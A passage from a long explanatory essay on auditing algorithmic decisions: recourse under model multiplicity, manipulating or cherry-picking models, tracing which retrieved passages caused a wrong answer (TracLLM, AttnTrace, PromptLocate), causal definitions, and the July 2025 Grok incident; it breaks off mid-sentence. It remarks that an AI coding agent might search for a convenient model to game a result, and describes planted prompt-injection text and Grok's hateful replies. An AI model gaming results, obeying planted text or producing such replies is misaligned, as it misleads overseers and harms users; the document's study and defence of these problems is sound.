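Here x₀ is the applicant's current data, x is the changed data, and ℓ is a penalty that shrinks as a model gets closer to approval. The effort the change requires, c, must stay within a limit δ. The algorithm, ORPM, starts by giving every model equal weight and finds the change within that limit that has the lowest weighted penalty across the models. It then increases the weights of the models with the highest penalties and repeats the search.

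Jabbari proves that after T rounds, the result is within

2B√(ln n / T)

of an equilibrium, plus any error in the searches, where B is the largest possible penalty. For 24 models and a B of 1, this guarantees a gap of no more than about 0.25 after 200 rounds. In practice the algorithm does much better. Outside one dataset, running it for 1,000 rounds instead of 200 improved the success rate in only 3 of 135 configurations.

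The guarantee applies to a random mixture of the changes found along the way, whereas an applicant needs one piece of advice. It extends to a single change if the penalties are convex, which neural networks generally do not satisfy. No algorithm can help if the models have no affordable change in common. Jabbari measured how often that happens on the German Credit data, with a budget of two standard deviations:

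| Requirement | 24 linear models | 12 decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| A change works for one model (average) | 92.5% | 99.5% |
| Every model has a change that works for it | 64.4% | 94.5% |
| One change works for every model | 57.2% | 53.4% |

With the linear models, the main difficulty was that at least one of them could not be satisfied by any change of the allowed size. With the trees, nearly every applicant could satisfy each model separately, but the changes conflicted. Allowing changes of up to five standard deviations almost entirely solved the problem for both.

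Advice that works for the listed models can still fail for others. With linear models on Give Me Some Credit, ORPM's advice worked for all 24 models on the list in 100% of cases, and for all of 50 new ones in 0%. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2025), in *ElliCE*, instead approximate the whole Rashomon set as an ellipsoid around the best model, and their method succeeded in 99% of cases on the same new models. It accepts a change only if

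θ̂ᵀx − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x) ≥ t

where θ̂ᵀx is the best model's score, t is the pass mark and H describes how sharply the loss rises as the weights change. The square root is a safety margin for the least favourable model in the ellipsoid. The guarantee covers linear models, or only the last layer of a neural network.

The margin is larger for unusual profiles. If the two features are savings and income, with a correlation of 0.8, the margin for someone one standard deviation above average on savings and one below on income is three times the margin for someone one above on both. Advice that is safe across models therefore tends to move people toward common profiles.

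Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that this is unfair to minorities, whose successful members may have different profiles from the majority's. On most of the 36 datasets they studied, recourse that survived model updates more often also had a larger gap in burden between groups. Jabbari found a similar problem with 12 decision trees on Give Me Some Credit. The success rates of people under 40 and older people differed by 7 percentage points for a single model on average, and by 30 points when one change had to satisfy all 12 trees, with the younger group doing worse.

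### Letting the models argue

A lender could also keep several models and combine their decisions. With a simple majority vote, the models that voted for a refusal may still disagree about what would reverse it. *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (Jiang, Rago and colleagues, 2025) uses a formal theory of argument to choose the decision and the explanations together.

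The method treats each model and its counterfactual as separate arguments. Two models attack each other if they reach different decisions about the applicant. If they reach the same decision, one model and the other's counterfactual attack each other when that counterfactual would not change the first model's decision. The method looks for the largest group of models and counterfactuals whose members do not attack each other and can counter every attack from outside. In the version that Jiang and colleagues favour, every counterfactual in the group would change the decision of every model in it.

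This method can overrule the majority. Suppose three models refuse an applicant and each accepts only its own counterfactual, while two models approve and each accepts the other's. The two approving models form the largest consistent group, so the applicant gets the loan. In tests on three datasets, with groups of 10 to 30 neural networks, the method was about as accurate as majority voting. But a lender might struggle to justify a decision that depended on how consistent the explanations were with each other. An auditor needs to examine how the whole combination behaves, because that is the deployed system.

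### Choosing a model on purpose

Ganesh and colleagues propose that lenders, not applicants, do more of the work of keeping advice valid. When updating its system, a lender could train several equally good models and deploy one that honours the advice it has already given. If a random good model would honour a person's advice with probability p, then at least one of k independent models will do so with probability

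1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 0.5 and k = 3 this is 87.5%. The formula covers one person, but the lender has to use the same model for everyone, so in the experiments it picks the model that honours the most advice. This helped most where a random model would have honoured a moderate share. Choosing a model this way would also be one way to treat an explanation as a promise, as Wachter and colleagues have suggested.

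A lender can use the same freedom against applicants. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to get a convenient model. In *hard manipulation*, someone edits a trained model's parameters. In *soft manipulation*, someone trains many reasonable models and keeps the one that gives the desired answer.

Their theorem about hard manipulation covers models of the form

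f(x) = ψ(θᵀφ(x))

where φ(x) is a list of numbers that the model computes from a person's data, θ holds the weights, and ψ is an increasing function that turns the score into a prediction. An editor can set any one person's prediction to any value ψ can take, without altering the others, if and only if the lists φ(x) are linearly independent, so that no list is a weighted sum of the others. (People with identical lists always change together.)

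Suppose applicant A has the list (1, 0) and applicant B has (1, 1). Raising the first weight by 2 and lowering the second by 2 adds 2 to A's score and leaves B's unchanged. If we add an applicant C with (0, 1), B's list is the sum of the other two, so no change to the weights can change only A's score. For the general case, Chou and colleagues take w, the part of A's list at right angles to all the others. Adding Δw/‖w‖² to the weights changes A's score by Δ and leaves everyone else's unchanged. If the lists are linearly independent, w is not zero.

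Changing a model's prediction for one person barely affects its measured performance. Suppose a model's average squared error is 0.2 on 2,000 people, and an editor raises the predicted chance of repaying from 0.4 to 0.6 for someone who did not repay. That person's squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.36, but the average rises by only 0.0001, far less than the 0.002 that a 1% tolerance allows. On four standard datasets, Chou and colleagues found that they could reverse the decision for all but one of the people they considered while staying within the 1% tolerance.

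Soft manipulation is less powerful but much easier to defend. They trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models per dataset and counted the people for whom at least one near-equal model reversed the best model's decision:

| Tolerance | Home-equity loans | Rearrest (COMPAS) | Income (Adult) | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 25% | 2% | 42% |
| 1% | 13% | 38% | 5% | 49% |
| 1%, with four extra checks | 9% | 23% | 3% | 35% |
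| 5% | 62% | 76% | 18% | 69% |

The extra checks on other measures of accuracy and on the treatment of different groups helped, but a motivated party could still have reversed about a third of the German credit decisions with a model that passed them all. An AI coding agent told to improve a particular result might search for such a model even without bad intentions.

A convenient model can also support a convenient claim about the world. Chou and colleagues estimated how much climate change contributed to extreme wildfire growth in California, using the formula

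1 − p₁/p₀

where p₀ is the share of fire days with extreme growth and p₁ is the predicted share in a pre-industrial climate. The observed share was 2.1% and the best model predicted 1.4%, giving 0.32. Choosing among near-equal models moved the result to anything from −0.11 to 0.48. Nobody can observe the pre-industrial version of those days, so accuracy on the observed days does little to settle which prediction is right. The extra checks narrowed the range to between 0.01 and 0.32, which would still matter a great deal in a lawsuit over damages.

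### What disclosure would reveal

Someone who only queries a model cannot tell whether its owner edited it or selected it from thousands. An auditor with the training code and data can detect editing (hard manipulation), because retraining produces the unedited model. The auditor still cannot detect selection (soft manipulation), because retraining reproduces the chosen model exactly and reveals nothing about the models the owner discarded.

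Chou and colleagues recommend *pre-registration*, which means the developer commits in advance to which models to try and how to choose among them. An auditor can then check that the final model came from that search. This suits one-off analyses such as expert evidence in court. It only works if the developer hasn't already run the search in private, so where possible the developer should commit to the plan before getting access to the data. Their review of 54 laws, guidance documents and standards found that every sector required some documentation but none required pre-registration.

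Lenders update their models too often to follow a fixed plan, so the recommendation for them is to keep dated versions and judge each dispute by the version in use at the time. A lender that fixed its model before a person applied could hardly have chosen it to refuse that person, but it could still have chosen a model that gave it convenient results for a whole group of applicants.

If two parties have produced rival models, they could use Reconcile, a method that finds groups of people on whom the models disagree and corrects whichever model is further from the observed outcomes. Chou and colleagues tested it with a rival chosen to reverse each person's decision. Reconcile produced the reversed decision in 6.5% of cases on the home-equity data and 42% on German Credit, compared with 1% and 20% for a randomly chosen rival. Many random rivals agreed with the original decision from the start,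 so the comparison exaggerates how much Reconcile favours a manipulator. Even so, Reconcile does not remove the advantage of searching for a convenient model, and the other side would need to know how many models the manipulator had tried.

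## A wrong answer drawn from many documents: which passage caused it

In 2024, Google's AI Overviews, which writes answers above the ordinary search results, suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off. The advice came from a joke on Reddit that the system had passed to its language model. Many AI systems similarly retrieve passages from the web or a database, and a model then writes an answer based on them. An auditor may have the model and every passage it received and still not know which passage caused a false answer.

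*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) calls the search for the responsible passages *context traceback*. It is especially hard when an outsider has planted text in the sources, because several planted passages may each be enough to produce the false answer.

### Two sufficient passages and an idle one

Suppose a model received three passages, A, B and C. A and B make the same false claim, and either alone is enough to make the model repeat it. C is about something else. Let v(R) be the probability that the model gives the false answer when it receives only the passages in the set R. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume v(R) is 1 if R contains A or B, and 0 otherwise.

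The obvious test is *leave-one-out*, which removes one passage and runs the model again. The score for A is

v({A, B, C}) − v({B, C}) = 1 − 1 = 0

B and C also score 0. Because the wrong answer is overdetermined, the test can't distinguish the two passages that matter from the one that doesn't.

The opposite test gives the model one passage at a time. A and B then score 1 and C scores 0, which is much better. But this test fails when an answer depends on more than one passage. In an example from Wang, Zou and colleagues, one passage states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie. The model answers that Alice is taller than Charlie only when it is given both.

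The *Shapley value*, the rule from game theory behind SHAP, handles both situations. It imagines adding the passages one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each passage the average amount by which it raises v when it arrives. Three passages have six possible orders. A raises v from 0 to 1 in the three orders where it comes before B, B does so in the other three, and C never does. The Shapley values are therefore 1/2, 1/2 and 0. As a formula, for n passages,

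φ(A) = sum over all sets R without A of [|R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n!] × [v(R ∪ {A}) − v(R)]

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the passages in R come before A. In the example, the empty set contributes 1/3 × 1 and {C} contributes 1/6 × 1. Sets containing B contribute nothing, so the total is 1/2.

Shapley values divide a fixed total, so five passages that are each sufficient would get only 1/5 each, and a planted passage can look less important because there are more like it. Two scores of 1/2 are also ambiguous, because A and B would get them whether either passage was enough or the model needed both. Leave-one-out would separate the two cases, since each passage would score 0 if either was enough and 1 if the model needed both.

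### Searching in groups

Fifty passages have about 10¹⁵ subsets, so analysts estimate Shapley values from a sample of random orders. This is still slow for long inputs. TracLLM is faster because it scores groups of passages and discards most of them early.

If there are 200 passages and the auditor wants the five most important, TracLLM keeps halving the collection until it has more than five groups, which gives eight groups of 25. It then estimates a Shapley value for each group as if it were a single passage, keeps the five highest-scoring groups, and splits each in two. After six rounds of scoring, every remaining group is a single passage. With 20 random orders per round, this takes fewer than 1,200 runs of the model, compared with 4,000 for scoring all 200 passages separately.

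TracLLM also averages only the largest 20% of a group's gains, because a passage may contribute a lot in some orders and nothing in others. It repeats the search with leave-one-out and single-passage scores, and gives each passage the highest of its three scores. These changes help it find planted text, but the scores are no longer shares of the credit. In the example, the largest gains for A and B are all 1, so each would score 1 instead of 1/2.

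Wang, Zou and colleagues prove that with exact Shapley values, the search cannot miss an important passage if any one of a set of passages is enough for the answer, or if the model needs all of them. The auditor must also ask for at least as many passages as the set contains. The proof works because a group without any important passage never changes the answer, so its Shapley value is zero, while a group with one has a positive value and the search keeps it in each round. Real cases may fit neither pattern. For example, the theorem does not apply if passage A alone would be enough and so would passages B and C together.

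### Reading the model's attention

A faster approach is to use the model's attention weights. As the model writes each token, every attention head assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights add up to 1. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) averages the weights over all heads, layers and answer tokens. It then scores each passage by its five highest-weighted tokens, because much of the attention goes to a few tokens such as full stops.

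Redundant passages cause trouble here too, because identical tokens split the weight. A token's weight is its strength divided by the total strength of all the tokens. Suppose a key token in A has a strength of 90 and the other tokens total 10, so its weight is 0.9. If B contains an identical token, each gets 90/190, or about 0.47. With five such passages, each gets about 0.2. In general, none of m identical tokens can get more than 1/m.

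AttnTrace therefore scores 30 random subsets, each with 40% of the passages, and averages the results. With 50 passages, about 61% of the subsets that contain A leave out B. Suppose the strength of everything else shrinks in proportion, from 10 to 4. A's token then gets 90/94 when B is absent and 90/184 when B is present, for an average of about 0.78 over the subsets that contain A.

A passage could in principle receive a high attention weight without changing the answer. To check whether the passages AttnTrace ranked highest had affected the answer, Wang, Geng and colleagues removed the top five and ran the model again. In one test with text planted in three places, the model gave the planted answer 77% of the time before the removal and 1% after.

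Both papers mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and made it always choose the most probable token. In one group of tests, the researchers planted text in five places in documents that averaged between 10,600 and 18,400 words, and divided the documents into 100-word passages. In the other, they planted five false passages per question in databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, and the system retrieved 50 passages for each question. Each method had to name five passages. *Precision* is the share of the named passages that contained planted text, and *recall* is the share of planted passages that the method named. These are the results on one dataset from each group:

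| Method | Precision, long documents (MuSiQue) | Time per answer | Precision, retrieved passages (HotpotQA) | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 s | 0.27 | 27 s |
| One passage at a time | 0.94 | 4 s | 0.77 | 2 s |
| Shapley, 5 or 10 random orders | 0.68 | 456 s | 0.75 | 146 s |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 s | 0.80 | 135 s |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 22 s | 0.95 | 8 s |

Picking passages at random would give a precision of about 0.05 in the first group and 0.10 in the second, so leave-one-out did only somewhat better than chance. The plain Shapley method with 20 random orders matched TracLLM on the long documents but took 31 minutes per answer.

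Testing one passage at a time did as well as TracLLM on the long documents in about 1% of the time. That is because each planted passage was sufficient alone, which is exactly the situation this test handles well. When two planted passages worked only together, it found just 14% of them in long documents, while TracLLM found 95%. (The Grok incident raises the same problem with instructions.)

AttnTrace has the best results in the table and is fast enough for most investigations. For a single serious incident, though, the seven minutes TracLLM takes to run would hardly matter.

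### Looking for planted text directly

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for planted text without running the model that gave the answer. It searches in three steps for instructions in material that should contain only information.

The first step cuts the text into segments at the ends of sentences and wherever two neighbouring words have sufficiently dissimilar representations.

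The second step uses a detector, a language model trained to repeat a secret code and ignore the text that follows. If it fails to repeat the code, the text probably contains an instruction that diverted it. PromptLocate uses binary search to find the shortest opening stretch of the text that triggers the detector. Suppose the planted instruction is in the 11th of 16 segments. The detector finds segments 1–8 clean, 1–12 contaminated, 1–10 clean and 1–11 contaminated, so four tests locate the instruction. PromptLocate then sets the 11th segment aside and repeats the search on the rest until the detector finds nothing more.

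The third step looks for planted material that contains no instruction of its own but accompanies one. PromptLocate uses a small language model to calculate

log P(later text | earlier text) − log P(later text | earlier text and suspect segments)

If the later text has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ without the suspect segments and 10⁻²³ with them, the result is the natural log of 1,000, or about 6.9. A positive result means the suspect segments make the later text less predictable, so they may not belong in the document. The method labels them as planted if the detector also finds the text clean without them.

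On a benchmark of short language tasks, PromptLocate's precision and recall were both between 0.95 and 1, and it took about 11 seconds per sample on a modest graphics card. Jia and colleagues report times for samples of 76 and 356 words, far shorter than the documents in the TracLLM tests. When Wang, Geng and colleagues tried PromptLocate on the long MuSiQue documents, 93% of the text it flagged was clean. They suspect this happened because its detector was not trained on long texts.

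Even a perfect detector would not show what caused an answer. If the model did not follow a planted instruction but repeated a false claim from a page written in good faith, PromptLocate would still flag the instruction. It would probably also miss the glue comment, which was a joke for human readers and contained no instruction for an AI system. TracLLM found that comment when Wang, Zou and colleagues used it to pick the most important of 303 comments from the Reddit thread, though they used Llama instead of Google's model.

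### Why planted passages may flatter a method

Researchers plant text so that they know what caused the wrong answer. Nobody knows the true causes of an ordinary wrong answer, so researchers could not calculate precision or recall for it.

The answer key is imperfect, however. In a HotpotQA test with three planted passages per question, the model gave the planted answer to 68% of the questions, but it also gave that answer to 17% of them when no text was planted. Up to a quarter of the answers the test attributes to planted text might therefore have appeared without it.

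Planted text is also unusually easy to find because it is concentrated in a few places, often stands out from its surroundings, and has a large effect. Real causes may be spread across many more passages. Suppose ten passages each make a false answer 8 percentage points more likely, together raising its probability from 10% to 90%. Each has a Shapley value of 0.08, so random noise would determine which five made a top-five list. Removing those five would still leave a 50% chance of the false answer. The most accurate report would be that no small group of passages was responsible, but a method that always returns five passages cannot produce that result.

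There is much less evidence from cases without planted text. Wang, Zou and colleagues used TracLLM to identify the single most important passage for ordinary answers to factual questions. GPT-4o-mini, which they used as a judge, rated 77% of these passages as supporting the answer. But a passage can support an answer without having caused it, because the model may have learned the answer in training. Running the model without any passages would help to check this.

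The same caution applies to AttnTrace's results on models whose attention weights are not public. AttnTrace used Llama as a substitute and found 92% of the text planted in long documents given to GPT-5. This probably works because text written to steer one model tends to affect others similarly. For a subtler error, the two models might rely on different passages, as equally accurate lending models can rely on different features.

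All three papers share an author, Jinyuan Jia of Pennsylvania State University, and AttnTrace reuses TracLLM's test data, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

### Which passage counts as the cause

Even if all these methods worked perfectly, people could disagree about how to describe the roles of A and B. One option is to list every *minimal sufficient set*, meaning every set of passages that is enough to produce the answer and contains no unnecessary passages. In the example, these sets are {A} and {B}.

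Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2024) apply this idea to images in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, with pixels in place of passages. They found more than one separate explanation for about 96% of their test images. In one photograph labelled "tennis racket", part of the racket was enough to produce the label, and so were the player's shorts. An explanation that mentioned only the racket would have hidden the classifier's mistake of labelling shorts as a racket. But a complete list of explanations can be too long to compile. If any 25 of 50 passages were enough to produce an answer, and no fewer were, there would be about 126 trillion minimal sufficient sets.

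Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's *degree of responsibility* instead gives each candidate a number,

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the candidate. For A, k is 1: once B is gone, removing A changes the answer. A's responsibility is therefore 1/2, and so is B's. No change would make C matter, so C gets 0. These are the same numbers as the Shapley values, but the two measures can differ. If the model had needed both A and B, k would be 0 and each would have a responsibility of 1, while the Shapley values would still be 1/2. (The degree of blame, a related measure that also considers what someone knew, comes up with the financial assistant.)

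A third option is to define what counts as a cause. Halpern and Judea Pearl published two versions of such a definition in the 2000s, and Halpern modified it in 2015. The versions differ in what one may change while testing a possible cause. The earlier ones allow the tester, within limits, to set other parts of the situation to values they did not have. The tester can remove B and see that A then makes a difference, so A is a cause, and B is one by the same reasoning.

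The modified version lets the tester hold other parts of the situation fixed only as they actually were. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, set out its three conditions for a set of factors to be a cause:

- The factors and the outcome actually occurred.
- Changing the factors would have prevented the outcome, with some (or no) other parts of the situation held fixed as they actually were.
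- No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

A fails the second condition because B was actually present, so holding B fixed does not help. Removing A or B alone does not prevent the false answer, but removing both does. The cause is therefore the pair {A, B}, and each passage is part of it. The set {A, B, C} fails the third condition, so C is not part of the cause.

| Test or definition | A | B | C |
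|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One passage at a time | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Earlier Halpern–Pearl versions | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl version | Part of a cause | Part of a cause | Not a cause |

### When one cause gets there first

Philosophers often discuss redundant causes with a story about two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw stones at a bottle. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two versions. If both stones hit at the same moment, the case is like A and B. If Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters the bottle, most people would say that her throw, not Billy's, caused it to break. In this second case, called *preemption*, one cause produces the effect and prevents a backup from doing so.

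Removing throws gives the same results in both cases. The bottle still breaks if only one child throws, and survives only if neither does. Any measure calculated from these results alone must assign both children the same value, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2 even if Billy's stone never touched the bottle.

The modified Halpern–Pearl definition can distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's because it also includes what happened between the throws and the bottle breaking. In the preemption case, Billy's stone did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so Suzy's throw is a cause. No actual fact we could hold fixed would make the bottle's breaking depend on Billy's throw.

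Suppose a system reads passages one at a time and stops when it finds an answer. If A came first, the system never read B, but removing each passage in turn would give the same results as if it had read both. A log of which passages the system opened would show which one caused the answer. When a model receives all the passages at once, there is no such log, and the auditor would have to examine what happened inside the model.

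### Redundant causes inside neural networks

Researchers usually study a model's internals by ablation, which has the same weakness as leave-one-out. Mueller argues that testing one component at a time systematically misses redundant causes, and that redundancy is common in neural networks. Suppose either of two neurons can push a third close to its maximum, and the model gives a certain answer 5% of the time with neither active, 99.3% with one, and 99.9998% with both. Switching off one neuron lowers the figure by only 0.7 percentage points, so a researcher who ignored effects smaller than one point would discard both neurons.

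Preemption also occurs inside language models. Mueller cites studies in which backup attention heads take over a function when researchers disable the head that normally performs it. These backups are easier to find than simultaneous causes, because a researcher can disable the main head and see what replaces it.

Mueller recommends switching components on where they are normally inactive, as well as switching them off. This can save many runs in the passage example. Suppose five of 50 passages are each sufficient to produce the wrong answer. An auditor who only removes passages will see no change until all five are gone, and there are about 2.1 million possible sets of five. Trying each passage alone takes 50 runs.

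It is less certain how often this matters inside large models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination among a large language model's components, and that when components have the same effect, their effects usually add up, so each remains detectable. The TracLLM and AttnTrace tests show that removing passages one at a time can fail when the passages are redundant, but the researchers created that redundancy on purpose.

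Urbaniak and colleagues have tried to make the Halpern–Pearl approach practical for larger problems. They use the example of a bank that checks men's credit and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, is refused. Changing only her gender would not have helped, because the bank would then have found her bad credit, and neither would changing only her credit. But she did not fail a credit check. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender is the cause. SHAP tends to split the responsibility about evenly between her gender and her credit.

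An exact calculation must search every combination of possible causes and facts to hold fixed, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Urbaniak and colleagues instead sample combinations at random and measure how often changing the candidate causes changes the outcome. Their method agreed with the standard verdicts in all ten checks on an artificial model that included overdetermination and preemption. With a 60-minute limit, the exact search failed at 17 variables, while the sampling method kept working up to somewhere between 73 and 145. At 89 variables, it still identified causes correctly 85% of the time.

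That would cover 50 retrieved passages, but the analyst still has to choose how likely each combination is to be drawn. This choice affects the scores, much as the distance measure affected which change a lender reported. Random draws can miss a rare combination that matters. The method also needs a causal model of the steps between input and output. An auditor can run a language model on any set of passages, but deciding which of its internal steps to treat as facts is much harder.

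### Disagreements about facts and about words

Two auditors could run the model on all eight combinations of A, B and C, agree on every result, and still disagree about whether A caused the false answer. One might use an earlier Halpern–Pearl definition and call A a cause, while the other uses the modified version and calls it part of a cause. No further experiment could settle this, because they disagree only about the meaning of "cause". Experiments also can't settle whether A's share should be 1/2 or 1, since that too depends on the definition.

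Other disagreements are about facts. The auditors can test the model to find out whether A would have been enough without B. Whether the system stopped reading before it reached B is a fact about what happened, although the evidence may be lost. More experiments could show how much redundancy neural networks contain and how well attention weights predict the effect of removing a passage.

Choosing a definition is not completely arbitrary, though. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) argues that researchers have relied too much on intuitions about examples, which are often subjective, and should ask what the concept is for. He thinks statements about causes help people learn and communicate how a system works, so he counts something as a cause if the outcome would depend on it in a suitably simplified model. In the preemption story, this model leaves out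 the link from Billy's stone hitting the bottle to the bottle breaking. The bottle might then have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause.

An operator who wants to stop the false answer needs to know about the pair {A, B}, because deleting only one passage would not stop it. Someone cleaning up the database needs the separate sets {A} and {B}, because either passage could mislead the model again in another conversation. With only three passages, an auditor can publish the results of all eight runs and let readers apply whichever definition suits their purpose.

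## Grok in July 2025: which instructions were to blame

In July 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had to find out which parts of the input to its chatbot, Grok, had led it to praise Adolf Hitler. Grok has an account on the social network X that replies publicly when users tag it. For each reply, the model receives a system prompt and the posts it is answering, and it may also search X for others. xAI blamed three lines of instructions. Those lines probably mattered, but the tests xAI described could not rule out the model itself as another cause.

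### From the new instructions to the shutdown

On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI changed Grok's published system prompt over that weekend. The company added instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

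Grok was already giving some slanted replies. Fast Company's *Inside Elon Musk's Grok* (2025) quotes one about "anti-white stereotypes" in Hollywood and dates it only to a Saturday. That must be July 5, because *No, Grok, No*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, quoted the same reply on July 9. Later in the thread, Grok wrote that Jewish executives dominate the major studios and influence films with themes that some view as subversive.

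At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated code that prepares the model's input. According to the company's account, which the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces in full, the update accidentally added an old set of instructions. It was then 8 AM in Poland, where users soon noticed a difference. 80,000 Hours' video documentary *MechaHitler* contrasts a neutral reply to Polish users from the day before with an obscene reply about a politician from that morning.

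Grok's best-known replies came after 8 AM Pacific on July 8, when a troll account named Cindy Steinberg celebrated the deaths of children in a Texas flood. Grok linked the surname to "anti-white" activism, recommended Hitler as the person to deal with it, and called itself MechaHitler, after a video game character. xAI disabled Grok's text replies at 3:13 PM, about 16 hours after the update.

The company's explanation changed over the next few days. Its first statement, which CBS News quotes, mentioned updating the model "where training could be improved". On July 9, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI posted its full account late on July 11 in California, or July 12 on the East Coast. It said that "multiple ablations and experiments" had singled out three of the added lines, which told Grok to

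- tell it like it is, without fear of offending people who are politically correct
- understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply
- reply like a human, keep things engaging and avoid repeating what the post already contains

xAI added that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

### Four candidate causes

According to xAI, the three lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce any leaning already present in a thread, including hate speech. The timing supports this, since the new published instructions were in place by July 6 but the praise for Hitler began only after the update on the night of July 7. However, the Hollywood thread began before the update, so the three lines can't explain every antisemitic reply that week.

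xAI's explanation also depends on users' posts, since matching a post's tone does harm only when the tone is harmful. The mirroring is fairly harmless in one example from *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of Grok's conversations on X, where a user swears at the chatbot and it swears back while correctly explaining why a dead animal's feet twitch in boiling water. Musk's remark put more of the blame on users. 80,000 Hours suggests that Grok may also have found its own viral replies when it searched X, which would have reinforced the Hitler persona, though outsiders don't know exactly how the search worked. Users' posts may not explain everything, since Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting.

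Many people first suspected the published change. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on July 10, 2025 that his best guess was the lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims (collected in Willison 2026). Wyatt Walls, whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed instead to a larger edit two days before the incident, which removed warnings to be cautious about X posts and search results. The line about politically incorrect claims was probably not enough by itself, because xAI brought it back on July 15, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, which mentions no second episode. But by then xAI had released a new model, Grok 4, and had changed other instructions.

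Others suspected the model's training. Mowshowitz assumed by default that xAI had fine-tuned Grok (trained it further on selected examples) and that changes to the instructions had contributed. He also raised *emergent misalignment* as a possibility, in which training a model to give bad answers in one area, such as insecure computer code, makes it behave badly in others. Experts cited by The American Prospect (2025) thought Musk was almost certainly fine-tuning Grok, changing its system prompt, or both.

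Musk blamed training for part of the problem. On July 12, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to use the system prompt to avoid both left-wing answers and another MechaHitler, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025). He was describing a general difficulty, not a test of what happened on July 8, but his post fits poorly with his company's statement that the cause was independent of the model.

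It is not certain which model was running. CBS News names Grok 3, while 80,000 Hours reports "decent evidence" that xAI had quietly introduced a newer reasoning model over the weekend. xAI's account does not give a version.

### Why ablations cannot clear the model

"Independent of the underlying language model" could mean only that the July 7 update changed the instructions and left the model's parameters alone. That is plausible, and checking it would take records of the update, not ablations. It could also mean that the model did not contribute to the replies. The ablations can't support that claim, because ablating line i measures

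r(M, I) − r(M, I without i)

where r is the rate of harmful replies, M is the model and I is the full set of instructions. The same model appears in both terms. The difference therefore shows how much the line contributes in that model, and leaves open how another model would have responded.

These invented results show what is missing. The posts are the same throughout.

| Model | Three lines present? | Rate if any model would fail | Rate if only Grok would fail |
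|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Yes | 20% | 20% |
| Grok | No | 0% | 0% |
| Other models | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| Other models | No | 0% | 0% |

Ablations on Grok can fill in only the first two rows, which are the same in both cases. In the last column, the lines and some property of Grok were both necessary causes, so xAI could have prevented the replies by changing either.

To find out which column is right, an auditor would run the same instructions and the same X threads on other models. A version of Grok from before its latest fine-tuning would be a much better choice than a competitor's model for testing whether the fine-tuning contributed. A competitor's model differs from Grok in almost everything, so the auditor would learn little about why the results differed. The auditor should also try other instructions on Grok, such as different ways of asking it to be engaging. If many of them led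 to hate speech, the model would be fragile regardless of which lines xAI added on July 7.

xAI reported that the incident affected no other services that used its models, and Mowshowitz heard the same about private chats with Grok. If those services used the same model, the model alone was not sufficient. It may still have been necessary.

Willison quotes Ian Bicking's objection that a small change to a system prompt could not push other companies' models into Nazism. If it could do so to Grok, Bicking argued, xAI's approach to safety must be looser. Mowshowitz was "very confident" that the published line about politically incorrect claims would not have caused anything similar in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Neither described a test, and both were writing before xAI disclosed the three lines. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) warns that users may also make the opposite mistake, attributing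 behaviour to a model's nature when it comes from a system prompt they can't see.

*AuAu* (2026) later made a similar comparison, giving many models the same authoritarian system prompt and measuring how far their answers moved on a scale from −1 to 1. The average shift was 0.15 for EuroLLM 9B, 0.50 for Qwen3 30B, 0.67 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.90 for Grok 4.1 Fast, so the same instructions had about six times as much effect on Grok as on EuroLLM. Grok was not unusual, as Gemini 3 was also among the models with the largest shifts. The study used a different prompt and a later Grok, so it is only indirect evidence about July 8, but it suggests that the choice of model matters.

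The Decoder reports that The New York Times tested other instructions on Grok, using xAI's *API*, the interface for software developers, to ask 41 political questions under system prompts from different dates. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) adds that by July 11, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right and about a third to the left. A version without xAI's editorial instructions was much more neutral. This is good evidence that instructions affect Grok's political slant, but the experiment did not test the three lines, which Willison notes were not among the system prompts xAI had published.

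### When lines work only together

Even if we accept the model as given, removing one line at a time can give a confusing picture of what each line does. Call the lines A, B and C, and suppose that the rate of harmful replies is

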